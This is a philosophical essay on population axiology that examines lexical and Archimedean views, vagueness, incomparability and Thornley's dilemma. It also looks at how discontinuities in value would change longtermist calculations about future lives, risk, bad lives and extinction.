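Mozaffar Qizilbash suggests that the boundary is vague. There may be no exact grade at which paintings pass from the best to kitsch, just as there is no exact number of grains at which a heap begins. This would explain why Griffin could say that a difference in kind arises at some stage without being able to say which.

Teruji Thomas supports the comparison with heaps by rewriting the population series as a sorites. As Broome presents the argument, a level of welfare is "super" if some number of people at that level would be better than the original excellent population. The levels near the top are super and the drab level is not, yet it seems that if any level is super, the next one down must be too. Thomas concludes that "better than" is vague. Broome replies that a term with a sharp boundary can produce the same puzzle. In a row of coins, each lighter than the last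 by less than any scale can detect, it is plausible that if one coin is above the average weight, the next is too, but "above the average weight" has an exact boundary.

Vagueness also does not remove the break. On the standard accounts, some grade is the last on the better side, although it is indeterminate which. Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* reports that Toby Handfield and Rabinowicz find it counterintuitive that one life is strongly superior to a slightly worse one, even if it is indeterminate where this happens. Nebel and Thomas do not find this counterintuitive. Appealing to vagueness therefore helps Griffin more against the demand to say where the break falls than against the objection that there is a break at all.

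### Incomparable neighbours

Parfit replies that neighbours in the series are often only "imprecisely equally good", meaning that neither is better and that slightly improving one would not always make it better than the other. Being a fairly successful writer might not be worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might not be worse than being a slightly more successful writer, though the first writer's life is worse than the second's. "Not worse than" is therefore not transitive, so the last member of a series can be worse than the first even if no member is worse than the one before it.

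Parfit applies this to human development. He imagines the best possible lives for people who stop developing at age 12, at age 11, and so on down to newborn babies. At each step, no number of the slightly less developed lives would be better than the more developed ones, but some number would not be worse. He can still hold that enough of the best adult lives are better than any number of lives with only a baby's pleasures.

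Arrhenius thinks an appeal to incomparability might work if the best things in life disappear as the series descends. But the lives at the bottom could contain as many of the best things as those at the top, but with much more suffering. It is then less clear why neighbours in the series should be incomparable.

Parfit also faces a version of the argument that supports each step with a variant of his Mere Addition Paradox. Suppose N people are at level 100. It seems better if N people are at 101 and a million times as many others are at 95, and better again if all of these people are at 99. A much larger population at 99 would then be better than the original one at 100, and similar steps lead down to lives barely worth living. Parfit answers that the mixed population and the one at 99 are only imprecisely equally good, because the best lives are slightly worse in the one at 99. He admits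 that this is not plausible in itself, but accepts it because he finds the Repugnant Conclusion even less plausible.

Handfield and Rabinowicz raise a more general difficulty, which Thornley illustrates with two job contracts. At the same salary, a contract for 40 hours of work a week is worse than one for a minute less. Raising the salary of the 40-hour contract might make the two incomparable, and raising it further would make the 40-hour contract better. In the population series, adding people can likewise turn a worse population into an incomparable one, but at some step no further addition can make it better. Thornley calls this radical incompleteness, a new phenomenon that differs from familiar hard choices. Broome argues that it can occur only where there is a level that no increase in numbers can overcome. That level blocks the Repugnant Conclusion by itself, so incomparability is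 not needed to explain why the argument fails.

### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley combines these difficulties into a dilemma for lexical views that keep both transitivity and separability. Suppose a series of tiny changes, such as adding one second of pain, turns a wonderful life into one barely worth living. If betterness is complete, at some point in the series a single life is better than any number of lives that differ from it only by one more second of pain. If betterness is incomplete, it must be radically so.

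A defender can reply that the extra second removes the last of the higher goods, for instance by breaking up the combination of goods that Griffin described. A tiny change would then make a large difference in value. Thornley thinks this reply hides the problem without solving it, because the two lives are still almost identical.

He then shows that Archimedean views, on which enough good lives can be better than any population, face a similar dilemma. By separability, any number of good lives is better than an empty world, and any number of bad lives is worse. One good life is therefore better than any number of bad ones. We can start with a long, turbulent life whose joys just outweigh its miseries, and add pain one second at a time until the life is bad. If betterness is complete, then at some point one more second of pain again makes such a difference that a single life without it is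 better than any number of almost identical lives with it.

The Archimedean can avoid this by saying that some lives in between are neither good nor bad, and that adding them makes the new population incomparable with the old one. Thornley shows that if such incomparability survives slight changes, then however good Heaven is and however bad Hell is, some number of these in-between lives is not worse than Heaven and not better than Hell. A group of in-between lives is incomparable with an empty world. If we improve one life in the group slightly, we can keep the two sides incomparable by adding enough in-between lives to the empty world. By repeating this, we can raise the whole group to a very good level, and by worsening lives instead, we can lower it to a very bad one, with the two sides still incomparable.

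The parallel is imperfect because on the Archimedean view the lives beyond the break are no longer good, which makes it less surprising that no number of them is enough. On the lexical view, they are still good, and each one makes the world better. But on both views, a single second of pain can determine whether any number of lives would be enough, and Griffin may be in a better position than either. If he gives up separability, the theorem requires only that enough lives on one side of that second outrank any number on the other, whereas a total view with complete betterness must hold that a single life does.

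## What would discontinuity change in calculations about the far future?

Comparisons between some excellent lives and a vast number of poorer ones also matter for decisions about the far future. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument for it relies on how many people may live in the future. Griffin never discussed this argument, but it typically uses the single additive scale that he questioned in his endnote.

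### The longtermist calculation

The argument multiplies three numbers: how many future lives are at stake, how much value each life adds, and how much an act changes the probability that these people will exist. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, calculate that there will be about 10¹⁷ future lives if ten billion people are alive at any time, each living for a century, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could support 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. With numbers this large, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems more valuable than almost anything we could do for people alive today.

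The third number requires a rule for comparing a sure outcome with a gamble. A ranking of populations doesn't supply one, because it compares only outcomes. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that this rule is a further assumption about risk. Even if the value of saving n lives rises in proportion to n, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice allow someone to be as cautious or as daring about lives saved as they like.

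### One act, three answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an act reduces the risk of losing 10⁴⁰ barely good lives by one in a million. On the total view, combined with expected value, the act is worth as much as saving 10⁴⁰ ÷ 10⁶ = 10³⁴ such lives for certain. At a welfare of 0.1 each, those lives contain 10³³ units, while ten billion excellent lives at 100 each contain 10¹².

Now suppose that barely good lives have bounded value, so that n of them are worth 100n/(n + 10¹⁰). The first ten billion are worth 50, and no number of them is worth 100. All 10⁴⁰ lives together are worth almost exactly 100, so the act is worth about 0.0001. If nobody else exists, a certainty of only about 10,000 barely good lives would be worth as much. Raising the number at stake from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵² makes almost no difference.

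When every life is barely good, these two views rank populations identically, because both count a larger population as better. They disagree about the act because expected value depends on the size of the numbers assigned to populations as well as their order. This is awkward for Griffin, who has doubts about cardinal scales. If only the order of the numbers has meaning, neither answer has a basis, and he would need some other rule for risk.

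On a lexical view like the earlier model with pairs of scores, the act's benefit counts only as a tie-breaker, so any alternative with the slightest expected gain in the higher goods is better. This assumes that all the lives at stake are barely good. If one in a trillion of them were excellent, the act would have a one-in-a-million chance of protecting 10²⁸ excellent lives, or 10²² in expectation. A lexical view can therefore make the far future as important as the total view does, if that future may contain enough excellent lives.

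### Populations that no one can affect

The bounded calculation assumed that no one else exists. But many people and animals have already lived, and there may be others on distant planets. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if this unaffected background population is large enough, many non-additive views agree with an additive one.

For example, the average view ranks populations by their average welfare, so population size makes no difference when everyone is equally well off. But suppose that there are also 10¹² background lives with an average welfare of 0. Adding a million lives at 10 raises the average by about 0.00001, and adding two million raises it by about twice as much, so the value of the extra lives is almost proportional to their number. In general, as the background population grows, the average view's rankings approach those of a critical-level view, on which a life at welfare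 w contributes w − c, where c is the average welfare of the background population.

Tarsney and Thomas prove the same result for variable value views, which multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises towards a limit. These views can contain the kind of discontinuity Griffin suggested. If the function is n/(n + 10¹⁰), slightly more than ten million lives at 100 are better than any number of lives at 0.1, although a single life at 100 is not. But with a large enough background population at an average welfare of 0, the view behaves like the total view. It then implies that, for any group of excellent lives, it would be better to add some much larger group of drab ones instead. Tarsney and Thomas call this Repugnant Addition and find it nearly as counterintuitive as the Repugnant Conclusion.

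Their theorem does not cover every bounded view. In the three-way example, as in Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's examples, the value of barely good lives levels off separately from that of other lives. If 10²⁰ barely good lives already exist, all further such lives can add only about 10⁻⁸ to the total, and the act is worth about 10⁻¹⁴. The background population therefore makes the act matter less compared with a benefit to excellent lives. The theorem also does not cover a view that gives each life a smaller weight than the next worse-off one, with the weights shrinking by a constant factor. Tarsney and Thomas show that this view comes to give absolute priority to the worse off, and that adding one excellent life can then be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it.

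Tarsney and Thomas include the Archimedean property in their definition of additivity, so lexical views don't count as additive. They say in a note that giving up this property may "complicate" arguments based on the size of the future without necessarily blocking them.

They show how much the background population matters with an example in which ten billion people now have a welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people would have a welfare of 2 if no catastrophe occurs. The chance of catastrophe is one half. With no background population, the average view implies that each living person should give up about two billionths of a unit of welfare to reduce the risk by one in a billion. With 10²⁰ background lives at an average welfare of 0, it implies that each should give up about 0.02 units, or 2% of their welfare, which is almost exactly the same as on the total view.

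A background of that size is plausible. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. But these numbers are far smaller than the 10⁴⁰ lives in the three-way example, so close agreement there would require enormous populations elsewhere in the universe. For variable value views in general, no fixed background size guarantees agreement, because the function can stay close to a straight line up to any population size.

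The welfare of the background population matters as well as its size. Its average welfare may be close to zero or slightly negative if it consists mostly of small wild animals, but could be high if most of it is flourishing alien civilisations, in which case adding 10⁴⁰ barely good lives would make things worse. Tarsney and Thomas admit that anything we say about this is very speculative.

### Small chances of superior goods

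Combining a lexical view with expected value has a different drawback. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a single excellent life at (100, 0) has an expected value of (10⁻¹⁰, 0), which outranks the certainty of 10⁴⁰ drab lives. The total view also favours some tiny chances of vast benefits, but the benefit has to grow as the chance shrinks. On the lexical view, one excellent life is enough however small the chance. Nebel called risk the most serious problem for views of this kind.

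His own lexical-threshold view helps in small cases but not in large ones. If we apply his threshold to expected totals, using the earlier figure of 1,000 points, a one-in-a-million chance of one excellent life gives a lead of only 0.0001 points. But the same chance of more than ten million excellent lives gives a lead above 1,000, so it outranks a guarantee of any number of drab lives. Longtermist arguments involve far more than ten million lives.

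Another response is to treat very small chances as zero. Petra Kosonen proposed this in reply to an argument by Nebel. The argument starts from the plausible claim that a guaranteed mediocre life is better for a person than a small enough chance of an excellent life and otherwise no life. If everyone who might exist faces this choice, the mediocre lives seem better for each of them, and so better overall, which leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Kosonen accepts the claim about each person but denies that the mediocre lives are therefore better overall. Some people are certain to have excellent lives, even though each person's chance of one may be small enough to ignore.

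Barrington (2022) argues in *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion* that this combination leads to something much worse. Suppose that we ignore probabilities below one in a million, and that lives at 80 or above are superior to all lower ones.

1. Option A gives someone a one-in-a-million chance of a life at 80 and otherwise no life. Option Z guarantees a life just below 80. We must prefer A, because only A offers a chance of a superior life.
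2. Now add a possibility with a probability just below one in a million, in which A leads to a hellish life at −100 and Z to a heavenly one at 100. We ignore it and still prefer A.
3. Add a million possibilities like this. If each falls short of one in a million by one in a billion, their total probability is 0.999, but we ignore every one of them.
4. In the only other case where A led to no life, let it lead to a life at −100 too. We still prefer A, because only superior lives affect the choice.

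Option A now leads to hell with a probability of 0.999999, and Z leads to heaven with a probability of 0.999, yet we prefer A. The same reasoning applies however many people each outcome contains. Giving equal priority to avoiding horrible lives, say those at −80 or below, doesn't help much, because A could instead lead to lives just above −80.

The argument depends on ignoring possibilities one at a time. Barrington concedes that a rule based on the total probability of a superior life would count the 0.999 chance that Z offers. But discounting was meant to keep very small chances from adding to an option's value, and it is unclear how such a rule would do this.

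### Bad lives

Griffin's endnote compares only good lives, but a long future would probably contain bad ones too. In *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, Baker (2024) distinguishes three lexical views by how they treat the extremes.

| View | Are enough heavenly lives better than any number of barely good ones? | Are enough hellish lives worse than any number of barely bad ones? |
|---|---|---|
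| Rosy View | Yes | No |
| Somber View | No | Yes |
| Heavy Tails | Yes | Yes |

Baker assumes that betterness is transitive and separable, and that adding a good life always makes things better. Given these assumptions, the Rosy View implies that some number of heavenly lives, together with any number of hellish ones, would be better than nobody existing. Baker calls this the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion.

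1. Some number of heavenly lives, say t, is better than any number of barely good lives.
2. For any number of barely bad lives, enough barely good lives would outweigh them. By separability and transitivity, t heavenly lives must outweigh them too.
3. On the Rosy View, for any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse.
4. Since t heavenly lives outweigh even those barely bad lives, they also outweigh the hellish ones.

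A defender could avoid this by accepting that enough hellish lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones. Baker objects that this requires a break between two neighbouring levels of bad lives, like those that spectrum arguments expose among good lives. Baker finds breaks among bad lives harder to accept, and thinks that ten billion lives just short of hellish would be worse than one hellish life.

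The Somber View also implies that a population with enough hellish lives is bad however many heavenly lives it contains. Baker finds this plausible in itself, because some suffering may be too horrific for anything to make up for it. But Baker expects many hellish lives in the future, because of past atrocities and possible future dictatorships or wars. If we combine the Somber View with expected value, the future is bad in expectation, and immediate painless extinction would be better. One could avoid this by setting the threshold for "enough" above the number of hellish lives that will ever exist, but Baker considers that ad hoc.

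Heavy Tails does not by itself favour extinction, because heavenly and hellish lives can outweigh each other. Baker considers it the most plausible of the three, but it implies that a population of one heavenly life and ten trillion barely bad ones would not be bad.

The best reply to the derivation rejects its second step. A defender of Griffin could say that barely good lives never outweigh barely bad ones, and that a population containing both may be incomparable with an empty world. This blocks the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion, but the defender must then say the same about even a single barely bad life. If some number of barely good lives could outweigh one barely bad life, a thousand times as many could outweigh a thousand. So the defender must say that 10⁴⁰ barely good lives and one barely bad life would not be better than no lives at all. Baker thinks this is poorly motivated, since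 each barely good life is supposed to make the world better.

Griffin could also escape the derivation by giving up separability, but doing so by bounding the value of good lives creates another problem. Baker thinks it extremely plausible that each further bad life makes things worse by as much as the last. Suppose that good lives can be worth at most 100 in total, while each barely bad life subtracts 0.1. A planet with a vast number of heavenly lives and one barely bad life might be good on its own. But a thousand such planets would be bad, because their bad lives subtract 100 and their good lives are worth less than that. If even one in a trillion of 10⁴⁰ future lives were barely bad, they would subtract 10²⁷. On this view, human survival is bad in expectation unless we can be confident of a future with very few bad lives. Bounding the badness of bad lives too would avoid this, but further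 suffering would then matter less the more suffering there already was.

### Extinction

Longtermist writers rarely discuss lexical views directly. Andreas Mogensen is an exception, and he considers them both as a reason to favour extinction and as a way to resist that conclusion. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) starts from two premises. First, enough tortured lives are worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. Second, for any number of good lives, enough lives that are almost worth living would outweigh them. Together with completeness, transitivity and separability, these premises imply that no number of good lives can make up for a single tortured one. The proof uses the same replacement argument that shows weak superiority collapses into strong superiority.

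This seems to imply that extinction would be better than survival, since someone will almost certainly live a tortured life. Mogensen urges caution because the relevant level of suffering might be so extreme that no one ever reaches it, and because a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what we ought to do. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *comments on the weight of suffering* add that one could combine the conclusion with other principles of value, and also question whether extinction would be bad if it resulted from people choosing not to have children.

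Giving up completeness does not help much, because some number of tortured lives would still outweigh any number of good ones. Mogensen suggests ten billion as a reasonable figure. On one estimate, the expected number of future people is 10²⁸. The expected number of tortured lives would then stay below ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life were less than one in 10¹⁸.

Mogensen's alternative is to reject the second premise, as a lexical version of the total view does. If an excellent human life scores (100, 0) and a life barely not worth living scores (0, −0.1), no number of the barely bad lives outweighs the excellent one. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen applies this to the argument that humanity should die out because of what it does to farmed animals. The United States produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat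 in 2007. If their lives were only barely not worth living, a defender of lexical value could say that no number of such lives outweighs the best human lives.

A similar reply is available if wild animals have lives barely worth living. Human civilisation displaces many of them, so choosing between human survival and extinction may be like choosing between Parfit's ten billion excellent lives and Z, where the lexical view favours the excellent lives.

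Both replies assume that the animals' lives score exactly zero on the higher dimension. If a chicken's suffering counted for even −0.001 there, 100,000 chickens would cancel out one excellent human life. In 2007, the United States produced that many chickens about every six minutes.
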